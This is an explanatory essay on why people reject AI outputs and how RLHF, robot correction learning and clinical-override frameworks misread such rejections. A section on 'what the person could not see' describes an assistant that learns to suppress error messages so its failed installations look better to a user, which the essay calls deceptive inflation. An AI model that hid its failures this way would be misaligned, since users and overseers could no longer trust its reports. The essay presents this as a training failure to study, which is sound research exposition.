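# Working Out Why a Person Rejected an AI's Output Before Training on the Rejection

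## What a rejection can mean

Companies train many of their AI systems partly on how people react to them. One such reaction is a rejection, in which a person declines, overrides, interrupts, corrects or marks down an AI's output. For example, a user marks a chatbot's answer with a thumbs-down, a programmer deletes a suggested line of code, a doctor prescribes something other than what the software recommended, or a householder pushes a robot arm out of the way. Rejections are easy to collect because people produce them in the course of ordinary use. The usual reading is that the output was bad, so the system should produce less of that kind.

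People often reject an AI's output because it is poor, but they also reject good outputs. A system that trains on every rejection as a sign of poor quality will change things that needed no change. Developers therefore need some idea of why a person rejected an output before training on the rejection.

### One thumbs-down, four causes

Suppose a person asks an assistant for a vegetarian dinner for four. The assistant proposes a chilli made from dried kidney beans, with a spoonful of peanut butter stirred in. The person clicks thumbs-down and closes the window. The company logs the request, the recipe and the click.

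The recipe may have been bad. Raw kidney beans contain a toxin, and a recipe that put them straight into a slow cooker on low, without boiling them first, could make four people ill. This is model error, meaning the output was wrong or poor by the person's own standard even though the system had the information to get it right. The system's skill should improve, and training that lowers the score of such recipes does some good.

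A person may also reject a good recipe because one of the guests is allergic to peanuts and nobody had told the assistant. The problem is missing context, so the assistant should ask about allergies or keep the answer on file. Training on the rejection as a sign of poor quality might steer the system away from peanuts for everybody, or just as easily away from another ingredient, such as chilli.

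Sometimes the person rejecting the output is the one who lacks a fact. Suppose the recipe correctly calls for boiling the beans hard for ten minutes before turning the heat down, and the person thinks this is a mistake that will turn the beans to mush. An unmentioned allergy would be a reason to change the recipe, but here the assistant should keep the boiling step and add a sentence on why it matters. Training that removed the step would make the recipe dangerous.

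A rejection can also come from differing values. The user may agree with the system that the chilli is cheap, full of fibre and low in salt, but still reject it because they like rich, salty food and know what it does to their blood pressure. The system should change what it predicts this user will like, while still suggesting the chilli to other people who would enjoy it.

Lastly, the person may think the chilli is a good idea but have only forty minutes, or no large pot. This is a human constraint, meaning that the person lacks the time, skill, tools or permission to act on the output, whatever its quality. The system may usefully note that weeknight dinners have to be quick, but it should not change the chilli's score.

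| Cause | What to update | What training on "bad output" does instead |
|---|---|---|
| Model error | The system's skill | Roughly the right thing |
| Missing context: the system lacks a fact | The system's information about the situation | Penalises a sound output for everyone |
| Missing context: the person lacks a fact | What the system explains to the person | Removes something correct |
| Differing values | The picture of this user | Imposes one person's taste on others |
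| Human constraint | Nothing in the judgement of quality | Penalises whatever is hard to act on |

These causes can overlap. A cook who has only forty minutes knows something the assistant did not, so a constraint could also count as missing context. A workable way to tell them apart is to ask what the person would do if the limit went away. The cook would make the chilli on Sunday, but the host would not serve peanuts to an allergic guest on any day. Causes can also combine, and a person in a hurry may reject a mediocre recipe that they would have accepted with more time.

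Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026) use the same principle in *Learning from Disagreement*, which sorts clinicians' overrides of medical software into five kinds and gives each an update target. They note that clinicians do not label their own overrides, so whoever trains the software has to infer the kind from patterns in the data. The standard training method does not make this inference.

### From a click to a reward

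That method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert's (2025) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes it in three steps. First, developers train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences and use them to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any output a numerical score. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its outputs score higher.

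A rejection is usually recorded in a preference pair, which consists of two outputs for the same request and a label for the one a person preferred. Paid annotators supply many of these labels, and users supply others by choosing between two answers. Many products also collect a thumbs up or down on a single answer. Some forms let people grade how much better one answer is, for instance on an eight-point scale, but developers commonly reduce the grade to a binary label before they train the reward model. Either way, the label is relative. As Lambert notes, the chosen answer is often only better than the other, not correct, and both answers in a pair may be right or both wrong.

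To turn labels into scores, developers need an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two outputs, then

P(person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Two outputs with equal scores each have a 50% probability of being chosen over the other. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring output's probability to 73%, and a lead of three points raises it to 95%. Only the gap matters, so adding the same number to every score doesn't change the probabilities. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible, so every recorded rejection lowers the rejected output's score relative to the chosen one's.

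*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that learning from human comparisons could work at scale. Contractors compared pairs of one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games, typically taking three to five seconds per comparison. From a few hundred to a few thousand of these judgements, the system learned a reward function good enough to train on. The paper likens the function's scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts who will win.

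Roboticists use a more general form of Bradley-Terry called Boltzmann rationality. The probability that a person chooses option c is proportional to e^(β·r(c)), where r(c) is the option's score and β is how reliably the person picks what is best for them. With two options, the rule reduces to Bradley-Terry with the gap in scores multiplied by β. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat almost anything a person does to a robot as a choice from a set of options, some of which nobody stated. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, explain that a person acts at random when β is zero and perfectly when it is infinite. Designers typically fix β in advance, though a robot can also estimate it.

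The value of β determines how strong the evidence from a single rejection is. Suppose that, before the rejection, an output is equally likely to be one point better or one point worse than no output. A rejection raises the probability that it is worse from 50% to 73% if β is 1, to 95% if β is 3, and to only 55% if β is 0.2.

Under this rule, even switching a robot off gives information about reward. Jeon and colleagues treat it as a choice between two futures, one in which the robot carries on and one in which it stops where it is. The person chose the stop, so carrying on must have had the lower reward. Under the same rule, the thumbs-down on the chilli is a choice not to make it. But if the cook had no time, making the chilli was never an option, and turning it down reveals nothing about how good it was. Jeon and colleagues recognise more generally that when nobody observes the set of options,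 the designer may get it wrong and infer the wrong reward.

The choice model contains only one systematic cause of a rejection, which is lower reward. Any other influence on the person has to go into β or into a flat error rate, such as the 10% chance of a random answer that Christiano and colleagues allowed for. Random error does little lasting harm because it falls on both sides and averages out as labels accumulate. Lack of time pushes the person towards "no" every time, so its effect doesn't average out, and more data only strengthens the mistaken conclusion.

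### How much a rejection proves

A small calculation shows what is at stake. Suppose 90% of an assistant's outputs are good. Users reject 80% of the bad ones. They also reject 20% of the good ones, because they are short of time. Out of 1,000 outputs, 100 are bad and draw 80 rejections, while 900 are good and draw 180. By Bayes' rule,

P(output was bad, given a rejection) = 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18) = 0.08 / 0.26 ≈ 31%

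More than two thirds of the rejections concern good outputs. If time pressure led users to reject only 2% of the good outputs, those outputs would draw 18 rejections instead of 180, and the share of rejections that concern bad outputs would rise to 0.08 / 0.098, or about 82%. The assistant is equally good in both cases and users reject bad outputs at the same rate, so the change comes entirely from how busy users are.

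Once users turn down about 9% of good outputs for reasons of their own, half of all rejections are misleading. The problem gets worse as the assistant improves. If 98% of outputs are good and busy users still reject a fifth of the good ones, only about 7.5% of rejections concern a bad output. Treating rejections as errors may therefore work reasonably well for a developer's early product but fail for a later, better one.

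Mistaken rejections are more misleading when they fall mostly on one kind of good output. If people in a hurry rejected all good outputs at the same rate, they would still reject bad ones more often, and a reward model trained on enough of these rejections could still rank good above bad. But haste affects some good outputs more than others. Suppose a third of the good recipes take a long time to cook, and busy people reject 60% of those and none of the quick ones. The overall rejection rate for good recipes is still 20%, but the long ones are rejected nearly as often as bad recipes, at 60% against 80%. Training will then push the system towards quick dishes whether or not people prefer them.

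A company also can't tell which situation it is in from the overall rejection rate. A rate of 26% is consistent with the busy users just described. It is equally consistent with an assistant that gets nearly a third of its outputs wrong and users who have plenty of time and never reject a good one.

### The same behaviour, many explanations

Statisticians call this an identifiability problem, because different states of the world produce the same data and the data cannot show which one is true. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives an example. Alice takes the shortest route towards a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop near it, and ends up eating doughnuts. If she wanted doughnuts all along, her route was strange, because another branch was nearer her starting point. She may have wanted to eat at the café and given in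 to temptation, or she may have acted more or less at random. In a related example, a walker takes a longer route, perhaps to avoid the doughnuts or to reach a noodle shop that the walker does not know is closed. Different combinations of goals, beliefs and weaknesses could explain the same path.

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) model a person as a reward function, which is what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and contains all the person's rationality, irrationality and bias. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour and must infer both. Their first theorem is that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. The one-line proof is to choose the planner that produces the behaviour regardless of the reward.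 Observing the person for longer does not help, because the theorem already assumes the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation.

The natural reply is Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. It rescues many other inferences from the same kind of impasse. The main result of the paper is that it fails here. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that generates a thing, and they show that three absurd explanations come out close to the shortest possible:

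- The person wants nothing at all and just behaves this way.
- The person wants, at each moment, to do exactly what they are doing, and does it with perfect rationality.
- The person wants, at each moment, to avoid exactly what they are doing, and is perfectly irrational.

Each of these explanations consists of a description of the behaviour plus a line or two of code. No explanation can be much shorter, since it must contain enough to compute the behaviour. A believable explanation has to include far more, such as how strongly an irrelevant number sways a given person's bids for chocolate and why it sways their bids for wine less.

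Worse, any believable account of a rejection can be reversed without changing its predictions. Suppose the person wants the opposite of everything in the original account, and their planner seeks the worst outcome instead of the best. A user who rejected the chilli may have disliked it, or may have loved it and reliably click the opposite of what they feel. The reversed account makes the program only a few characters longer, so simplicity gives no reason to favour the sensible user. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a forum post about the paper, compares such pairs of accounts with scientific theories that make identical predictions, which no data can distinguish and which work equally well for prediction. An assistant, however, has to act on what it takes the person to want, and if it acts on the reversed account, it will do the opposite of what it should.

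Armstrong and Mindermann also give a less contrived example. Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls with a very strong hand, although Bob has been betting as if his were even stronger. Two opposite motives could explain her call. She may want to win his money and believe, based on the odds, that she will. Or she may want to charm him by losing, and believe from his confidence that he has the better hand.

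Someone who trains a chatbot may have less reason to worry about this result because part of it rests on argument rather than proof. Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language, so the theorem needs a "reasonable" one, and Armstrong and Mindermann present the claim that believable accounts are complicated as a conjecture. People also constantly judge what others want, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann take this to mean that people share assumptions about wants and rationality that they did not get from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions and think a few simple ones might be enough.

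Training on a rejection therefore requires an assumption about how the person makes choices. One such assumption is Boltzmann rationality, usually adopted for convenience. *Human irrationality (2021)* concludes that wrongly assuming a person is rational can leave a robot with a worse estimate of the reward than it had before it observed anything. It also concludes that if designers model a person's irrationality correctly, the irrational behaviour provides extra information about what the person wants.

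A newer result finds a similar tie inside preference pairs themselves. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, starts from the fact that people judge with limited attention, and writes the log-odds of choosing one output over another as

η + β·Δ

Here Δ is the gap in reward that the person would find after thinking it through, β is how much of that gap they notice, and η is a habit, such as favouring shorter answers. A 55–45 split between two answers may mean that they are nearly equal, with a gap of 0.2 that people notice in full, or that one is much better, with a gap of 2 of which people notice a tenth. Xing calls these cases "hard because close" and "hard because hidden". Only the combined quantity can be estimated from the labels, so collecting more of them does not separate the two cases. A general liking for concise answers also fits neatly into Bradley-Terry scores, so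 the fit cannot be used to identify it as a habit.

Uneven attention can even reverse a ranking. In one of Xing's examples, A is better than B and B is better than C, and most people choose correctly in every pairing. But they notice the difference between B and C far more readily than the other differences, so the fitted scores rank B first. Xing looked for signs of uneven attention in about 15,000 decisive votes on 32 language models from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare answers from two models. If one set of scores explained the votes, only chance would produce cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Cyclic patterns made up 4.2% of the signal, compared with about 2.5% expected by chance. The excess is small but unlikely to be luck (p = 0.008). It does not show that attention was the cause, since pooling voters with different tastes can also produce cycles.

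### Evidence that can break the tie

Other kinds of evidence can separate the causes, provided each comes with an assumption about people that one is prepared to defend.

A person's own words are the most direct evidence of why they rejected an output. A thumbs-down explained by "No time tonight" calls for a different update than one explained by "my guest can't eat peanuts", but a preference label doesn't record either reason. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback (2026)* notes that Bradley-Terry training models which answer won without recording which qualities decided the choice or how much each one counted. Relying on words assumes that people know why they said no and are willing to tell.

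Repeated observation works if a person's tastes stay the same while their circumstances change. Someone who rejects the chilli on four weekdays but cooks it on Sunday was probably short of time during the week. Evans and colleagues tested a version of this idea with a model that allowed for temptation and observed one agent on three trips. The agent chose doughnuts twice and the café once, yet the model put the probability that the agent preferred the café at 0.59, because the routes were consistent with someone who plans to eat well but gives in on reaching the doughnut shop. A model that didn't allow for temptation inferred that the agent preferred doughnuts. Still, 0.59 is not much above even odds, and many users give a system fewer than three observations.

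Comparing people of different ability can help show whether a rejection reflects a problem with the output or with the person's judgement. Singh and colleagues imagine a recommendation to start a heart drug that 15% of experienced physicians and 80% of newly qualified nurse practitioners decline. The gap suggests a lack of skill or confidence among the nurse practitioners, while the physicians' 15% is better evidence about the recommendation. This method requires clinicians of differing ability. It also assumes that the experienced physicians are right, so a bad habit they all shared would be mistaken for good judgement. Choices between pairs of answers are of little use here if there is no record of who made them. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment (2026)* cites a proof that when annotators differ in what they want, choices between two answers cannot reveal what kinds of annotator there are,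 and that rankings of three or more answers are necessary. Xing suggests also using response times, which may carry information that the choice itself does not.

Outcomes provide evidence from outside the person's judgement. In medicine they arrive weeks or months later, and Singh and colleagues warn against interpreting them naively. A patient who goes into hospital after a doctor declined a drug might have gone in anyway, and doctors may decline it more often for sicker patients. Working out the effect of the doctor's decision therefore takes the statistical methods that epidemiologists use to estimate treatment effects without an experiment. Checking a rejected recipe or piece of code can be simpler, because someone can cook the dish or run the code. Fifty such checks, on rejections picked at random, would be enough for a company to tell whether bad outputs account for 31% of its rejections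 or 82%.

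## A robot arm that notices it cannot explain a push

A robot arm carries a cup across a kitchen table, and the person beside it pushes the arm down because they think the cup is too high. The person is rejecting the planned path and wants the robot to keep cups near the table in future. But the robot's designers gave it no measure of distance to the table, so it cannot represent that goal. Bobu and colleagues built their method for this situation.

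A robot of this kind rates a path by its features, which are measurable aspects such as speed or distance to a laptop. A goal is a list of weights, written θ, that sets how much each feature counts. When someone pushes the arm, an ordinary learner works out the path that the push would lead to and compares its features with those of the planned path:

new θ = old θ − α·(features of corrected path − features of planned path)

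The number α sets the size of the step. The minus sign is there because the weights are penalties. If the push reduces a feature, the robot penalizes that feature more from then on.

This rule always attributes a push to features on the robot's list, even when the person pushed for another reason. In one of the paper's examples, the only feature on the list is distance to the table, and a person pushes the arm to make it hold a mug upright. Turning the mug also moves it up or down a little, so the ordinary learner changes the weight on table distance with each push, and the arm starts to swing up and down. This is misattribution, because the feature the learner adjusts did not cause the rejection.

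### Estimating how well any goal fits

Bobu and colleagues have the robot estimate β, the reliability number in the Boltzmann model, together with the goal, in four steps:

1. The robot starts with a probability b(θ, β) for every combination of a goal and a value of β.
2. After a push, it calculates how probable that push was under each combination.
3. It multiplies the two and rescales the results to add up to one: b′(θ, β) ∝ P(push | θ, β)·b(θ, β).
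4. It looks at β. If the most probable β is below a set threshold under every goal, the robot treats the push as one it cannot explain.

The last step works because a high β makes a push very improbable if it serves the goal badly, while a β near zero makes all pushes about equally likely. If a push serves none of the known goals, a low β fits it best under every goal. At β = 0 the push is equally probable under every goal, so step 3 leaves the robot's beliefs about the goal unchanged. Bobu and colleagues call the estimate of β the robot's situational confidence.

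Suppose two robots consider the same two goals, avoiding the laptop and taking the short way, and give each a probability of 50%. The person can push left, right or down. One robot fixes β at 2, while the other starts by treating 0 and 2 as equally likely values of β.

| Push | Score if the goal is to avoid the laptop | Score if the goal is the short way | Probability of the laptop goal, β fixed | Probability of the laptop goal, β estimated | Probability that β = 0 |
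|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, away from the laptop | 3 | 0 | 99.7% | 80% | 40% |
| Right, along the short way | 0 | 3 | 0.2% | 20% | 40% |
| Down, towards the table | 1 | 0 | 88% | 51% | 97% |

Pushing down is a poor way to pursue either goal, but it is slightly less bad for avoiding the laptop. The robot with a fixed β has to pick between the two, so one downward push makes it 88% sure of a goal the person never had in mind, and a second makes it 98% sure. The other robot stays at about 50% after both pushes. This caution also makes it slower to learn from a push that does make sense. It needs three leftward pushes to become 96% sure of the laptop goal, while the fixed-β robot is more than 96% sure after one.

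Updating every combination takes too long while someone is holding the arm, so for live corrections the researchers used a shortcut based on wasted effort. The robot computes the gentlest push that would have changed its known features by the same amount, and compares it with the actual push:

estimated β = k / (2λ·(effort of actual push − effort of gentlest push))

Effort is the squared strength of the push, k is the number of joints and λ is how much people mind effort. With seven joints and λ = 1, a push with an effort of 10 gives an estimate of 3.5 if an effort of 9 would have been enough, and 0.5 if 3 would have been enough. The estimate is high when someone pushes straight down to lower a cup, because little effort is wasted. It is low when someone turns the cup upright, because a change in height doesn't account for much of the effort. The robot uses this estimate and data from earlier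 pushes whose purpose the researchers knew to work out the probability p that a known feature explains the push. It then multiplies the ordinary step by p, so it learns less from a push that a known feature is less likely to explain.

### Tests on a seven-joint arm

The first test used demonstrations, in which a person guides the arm through the whole movement. Twelve people moved a coffee cup from a cupboard shelf to just above a table, passing a laptop. The robot considered 19 possible goals, each a mixture of three features (efficient movement, distance to the table and distance to the laptop), and nine values of β from 0.01 to 100. When the researchers asked people to avoid the laptop, the robot was highly confident in the right goal for 10 of the 12 demonstrations. When they asked people to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which the robot had no feature for, the robot spread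 its belief almost evenly over all the goals at the lowest values of β.

The researchers then collected single pushes from twelve more people and analysed them afterwards, varying which features the robot had. Estimated β was significantly higher when the robot had the feature the person was correcting (p = 0.0017). Pushes aimed at a missing feature still changed the known features noticeably, so an ordinary learner would have learned the wrong things from them.

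In the main user study, 12 participants corrected the arm while it worked and learned. It carried a cup too high in two tasks and held it at the wrong angle in two others. In each pair, the robot had the relevant feature for one task and lacked it for the other. Everyone tried both learning rules without knowing how they worked. Participants first watched the faulty path and the desired one, so that they all taught the same goal.

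The researchers measured how far the weights moved during learning, and also regret, here the gap between the features of the robot's path and those of the desired path. When the feature was missing, estimating β led to lower regret (p = 0.001) and less movement in the weights (p = 0.0025). When the feature was present, neither measure differed significantly between the two rules. In a survey, participants said that the robot with estimated β made fewer unwanted changes, but they didn't rate it better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted. This is to be expected, because ignoring a push about height protects the other weights but doesn't lower the cup.

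### When the estimate misleads

The robot can also mistake a push toward a goal it lacks for a slightly noisy push toward one it knows. Bobu and colleagues consider this perhaps their method's biggest limitation, and their own demonstrations include an example. They again asked people to keep the cup away from their bodies, but from a different starting point. Some of the routes also happened to stay clear of the laptop, and from these the robot inferred with high confidence that people cared about the laptop. The problem gets worse as the robot can represent more goals, because one of them will nearly always fit a single push. The only remedy the paper offers is to collect more, and more varied, input until no wrong goal fits all of it. A chatbot's reward model can represent far more than 19 goals, so at least one of them will usually fit a single thumbs-down.

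The method also cannot distinguish a missing goal from a wrong model of the person. When the researchers asked people to keep the cup close to the table, most lowered it gradually, which felt natural. The robot's formula added up the cup's distance from the table over the whole path, so the ideal movement was to lower the cup to the table at once and keep it there. A single demonstration therefore looked noisy even though the robot had the right feature, and the robot had to combine all 12 demonstrations to identify the goal clearly.

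### Options the person never had

A robot can misread a person's preferences by misjudging which options they were choosing between. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, describe a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy design caught their eye, without noticing a cheaper packet with more peanuts. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will infer that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

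Suppose the shopper is equally likely to prefer the flashy packet by two points or the plain one by two points, and β is 1. If the robot thinks they compared both, their buying the flashy packet raises the probability that they prefer it from 50% to 88%. If the robot knows they saw only the flashy packet, the probability stays at 50%, because they would have bought it either way.

Freedman and colleagues tested such mistakes in small simulated worlds where a route could cross lava. A simulated person showed the best route from one set of options, and a robot interpreted it as a choice from a different set. The researchers measured how much reward the robot lost compared with one that had the right set. The median loss was zero for every kind of mistake. The average loss was 0.23 when the robot's set contained all of the person's options plus a better one. It was 2.06, with a worst case of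 24.7, when each set had options that the other lacked and only the robot's contained the best one.

In the worst cases, the robot learned the opposite of what the person wanted. The person had only bad routes available and chose the least bad, but every other route in the robot's set was shorter and crossed less lava, so the robot concluded that the person wanted long routes through lava. Estimating β would not necessarily reveal the mistake, because a liking for lava explains the choice well.

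Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a large set of options, which makes this worst case less likely. That would not help in the peanut example, where the robot's set was already too large. Most of their experiments also use random sets, while real blind spots tend to follow a pattern. In a more realistic test, the person considered only routes that ended at the goal square, and this small bias alone caused the robot a loss of 0.67.

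### What the person could not see

A person can also have every option available and still misjudge the output because they saw only part of what happened. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that installs software while its user sees only a log. The assistant can add a few characters to a command so that error messages never reach the log.

Suppose two assistants each fail to install a program. The first leaves the error visible in its log, and the user scores this at −5. The second hides the error, which the user would score at −6 if they knew. They see only an empty log, and they think there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure and a 90% chance that the assistant never tried, which scores 0. The empty log is therefore worth −0.6 to them. With β at 1, they will reject the log with the visible error about 99% of the time, although it belongs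 to the better output. They would favour it only if they were more than 83% sure that the second assistant had hidden a failure.

Lang and colleagues call the resulting behaviour deceptive inflation, in which the system makes its work look better than it is. They call the opposite problem overjustification, in which the assistant does worse work to prove that it did the work. For example, some software installs silently when all goes well, and a suspicious user may take the silence to mean that the assistant skipped the step. If the user rejects silent successes, the assistant learns to print long logs that the user would rather not read. Suppose that what the user sees is fully determined by what happened. Lang and colleagues prove that if standard training then prefers a policy that is not truly best over one that is, the preferred policy must show at least one of these two faults.

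The natural fix is to model what the user could see and what they would conclude from it. In four small simulated cases, standard training never found the best policy, while training with the correct model of the user's beliefs found it in three. Lang and colleagues attribute one of those three successes to luck. In the error-hiding example, a successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, so developers can infer only an average value for the two from the user's choices. Even with a perfect model of the user, they couldn't tell how bad hiding errors is. Developers would also have to know what each user believes, which the researchers specified in the simulations.

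### Asking for the missing feature

If a robot ignores a push it can't explain, the person has to repeat it next time. Bobu and colleagues suggested that a robot working closely with someone could stop and ask instead. A follow-up, *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020), specified what to ask for. When estimated β falls below the threshold, the robot requests "feature traces", movements from a place where the missing feature is strong to one where it is weak. To teach distance from a laptop, a person holds the arm above the laptop and moves it away, several times and in different directions. The robot trains a small neural network on these traces, adds the result to its list of features, and then learns from the original push. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) extended the idea to teaching features one at a time before any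 demonstration of the full task.

More recent robots get much of this information from words. *QuickLAP* (2025) combines a push with a spoken or written remark. In a task where avoiding an obstacle conflicted with making progress, learning from pushes alone gave an error of 0.102 in the weights, and adding language reduced it to 0.044. Updating the weights from language alone did equally well, at 0.043, but the language model's prompt still described the push.

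*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) uses a user's sentence to change the robot's list of features. When a user objects, "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", a language model checks whether the existing features cover the complaint and, if they don't, writes code for a new one. It may then widen "laptop" to "electronics" and drop features that no longer seem relevant, such as distance to a bowl. The robot still learns from demonstrations how much each feature should count. Across seven simulated navigation problems, this method scored between 0.91 and 1.00 on a scale where 1 is ideal behaviour, while a method that could only add features scored as low as 0.59. Twelve people who typed corrections for a simulated arm also rated the full method significantly better than the add-only one at understanding their intent.

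Widening a feature means guessing what else the person cares about. Someone who protects a laptop probably wants to protect a phone too, but the paper acknowledges that the language model's common sense fails for personal or unusual preferences. In those cases the robot may overgeneralise, applying a remark to objects it was not about. The robot also ignores how strong a preference the person expresses. "Stay even further away" names a feature the robot already has, and the request for more distance does not change the weights.

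Sometimes the feature is on the list but the person taught it badly. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) observe in *Robots That Know What to Ask* that a feature people control carefully varies little between their demonstrations. Wide variation may mean that they don't care about the feature, or that they were busy with something else. The model gives each feature its own β, but the robot can infer only the product of β and the feature's weight from demonstrations, so it can't tell which explanation is right. It therefore names the feature it is unsure about and asks for new demonstrations that take that feature into account.

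Twelve people tried this with a real arm. After the robot named the feature, their new demonstrations raised the learned reward by 0.021 on a normalised scale. Demonstrations without guidance lowered it by 0.018, and those given after the robot showed its current path lowered it by 0.016. When the learning algorithm was not told which feature people had been attending to, the same feature-guided demonstrations lowered the reward by 0.017. The researchers had told participants that all the features mattered, so the study did not test whether the question can reveal real indifference.

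*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) replaced the new demonstrations with choices between two paths that differ mainly in the doubtful feature. In simulation, five such questions gave a reward 13% higher than five chosen by the standard method. In a study with 12 people, the targeted questions and a sentence naming the feature each improved what the robot learned. Participants rated the physical demand of answering at 3.8 on a standard workload scale, while a separate group had rated guiding the arm at 31.7.

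However, naming one feature can make people neglect the others. In simulations with a single doubtful feature, the reward peaked after a few guided questions and then declined, because the answers didn't show how to balance that feature against the rest. One participant likewise wasn't "sure how much to prioritize" the named feature.

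## Clinicians and warehouse workers who depart from a recommendation

People who push a robot arm usually know how they want it to move. A clinician who overrides medical software may have information about the patient that the software lacks, or may not know how to use the drug it recommends. The log records an override in either case. Singh and colleagues at the company Altitude encountered this problem on a live system for clinicians whose contracts pay for patients' outcomes. Their paper proposes a framework but does not test its predictions. Its override rates are illustrative, and they say they will report their validation separately.

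### Three clinicians and one drug

Their main example is a 67-year-old with heart failure. Guidelines recommend an SGLT2 inhibitor, which lowers the risk of hospitalization for heart failure by about 26%, and the software suggests starting one. Three clinicians see this suggestion. Clinician A, an experienced internist, checks the patient's kidney function and potassium and accepts it. Clinician B, a nurse practitioner two years out of training, agrees with the evidence but has never started anyone on the drug by himself, so he refers the patient to a cardiologist. Clinician C, also early in her career, accepts the suggestion, as she does 95% of the software's suggestions.

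Ordinary preference learning would count A's and C's acceptances as two votes for the drug and B's override as one against. Singh and colleagues argue that only A's decision is good evidence about the drug. B's override is evidence about what B feels able to do. If C accepts good and bad advice equally often, her acceptance doesn't change the odds that this advice is good.

In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026), a study of how experienced clinicians used AI information in complex decisions, participants often agreed with the information afterwards but said it had not influenced their decisions.

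### Five kinds of override

The table lists the five kinds of override in the framework and what each should change.

| Kind | What happened | Example | What to update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | The clinician knew something about the patient that the software did not | The patient admits to skipping tablets, which the chart doesn't show | The software's information about patients |
| Judgment | Both had the same facts and the clinician disagreed | An experienced internist declines the drug because the patient's potassium is 5.6 | The reward model |
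| Workflow | The clinician agreed but lacked time, staff or tools | There is no time to counsel the patient until next week | Nothing, and the override stays out of the training data |
| Protocol | A rule of the clinic took precedence | A cardiologist has to sign off on the drug | The software's record of the clinic's rules |
| Capability | The clinician lacked the skill or confidence to act | Clinician B refers the patient | The estimate of this clinician's skill |

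The last three kinds are all human constraints, but each needs a different remedy. More staff might prevent workflow overrides, and a checklist might prevent capability overrides, but protocol overrides will recur until the clinic changes its rule.

The table has no row for a patient who refuses the drug. A clinician who overrides the recommendation for that reason is passing on the patient's rejection. The software could treat the refusal as context if it updates only its information about that patient.

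To infer which kind an override is, Singh and colleagues propose a classifier that gives each kind a probability. It would use four clues:

- **The alternative the clinician chose.** A different drug of the same class suggests context or judgment, while a referral in place of the whole plan suggests protocol or capability.
- **The clinician's history.** Someone who overrides nearly everything about one disease may lack skill in it.
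- **Colleagues' decisions.** If 85% of skilled clinicians accept what this one rejects, capability becomes more likely.
- **A stated reason**, where the software asks for one.

The authors estimate that a clinician with 200 chronically ill patients sees 400 to 600 recommendations a week, so spending ten seconds typing an explanation for each decision would add 67 to 100 minutes to that week. They therefore want clinicians to be able to answer in one or two clicks.

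The framework also lets a clinician modify a recommendation, which a thumbs-down does not. For example, a clinician might order 5 mg of a drug when the software suggested 10 mg. That change is evidence that the recommendation was nearly right, and it shows which way to adjust it. For this reason, Singh and colleagues would give priority in training to modifications by skilled clinicians.

### Giving skilled clinicians more weight

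To learn from overrides, Singh and colleagues start from the Bradley-Terry model and let β, the reliability number, depend on skill:

P(clinician prefers own action to recommendation) = σ(β(κ)·[R(own action) − R(recommendation)])

β(κ) = β0 + β1·κ

Here σ(x) is 1 / (1 + e^−x), as in Bradley-Terry, and R is the value of an action for a patient in a given state under a given payment contract. κ is the clinician's skill in the relevant area, from 0 to 1. Everyone's decisions get the base weight β0, and β1 sets how much skill adds to it.

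Singh and colleagues include the contract because payment affects what clinicians do. A clinic that earns a fee for each visit gains from a referral, while one whose pay depends on controlling the disease gains from starting the drug now. Recording the contract could help developers avoid mistaking a financial habit for a medical opinion in training. But Singh and colleagues put the contract inside R, so the same drug can score differently for the same patient depending on the contract. They also write that the reward model should learn which action is clinically correct, which would require a medical score that doesn't change with the contract.

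The effects of contract and skill are hard to separate, because a clinic that has always referred heart patients will employ few people who have practised starting the drug. Singh and colleagues conclude that separating them would require comparing organisations with different contracts but overlapping levels of skill.

The skill weights are meant to prevent what they call suppression bias, in which software stops making a correct recommendation because too many of the people who receive it lack the skill to carry it out. In their illustration of the heart drug, the override rate is 15% among experienced internists, 55% among mid-career nurse practitioners and 80% among new ones. If a platform has 10 internists, 24 mid-career nurse practitioners and 16 new ones, the overall override rate is 55%. Bradley-Terry scores fitted to all 50 clinicians would place the drug 0.2 points below referral,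 while scores fitted to the internists alone would place it 1.7 points above.

A simplified vote shows how strong the weighting has to be. Suppose 70% of clinicians have a skill of 0.2 and override, while 30% have a skill of 0.9 and accept. The drug wins if

0.3·(β0 + 0.9·β1) > 0.7·(β0 + 0.2·β1)

This is true only when β1 is more than about 3.1 times β0. If they are equal, the overriders still come out ahead, 0.84 to 0.57. Singh and colleagues use the same 70% and 0.2 in their example and write that weighting restores the right order, but they give no values for β0 and β1. The threshold is lower in their full training objective, about 0.9, because β enters it twice, once in the choice probability and once as a multiplier on each decision.

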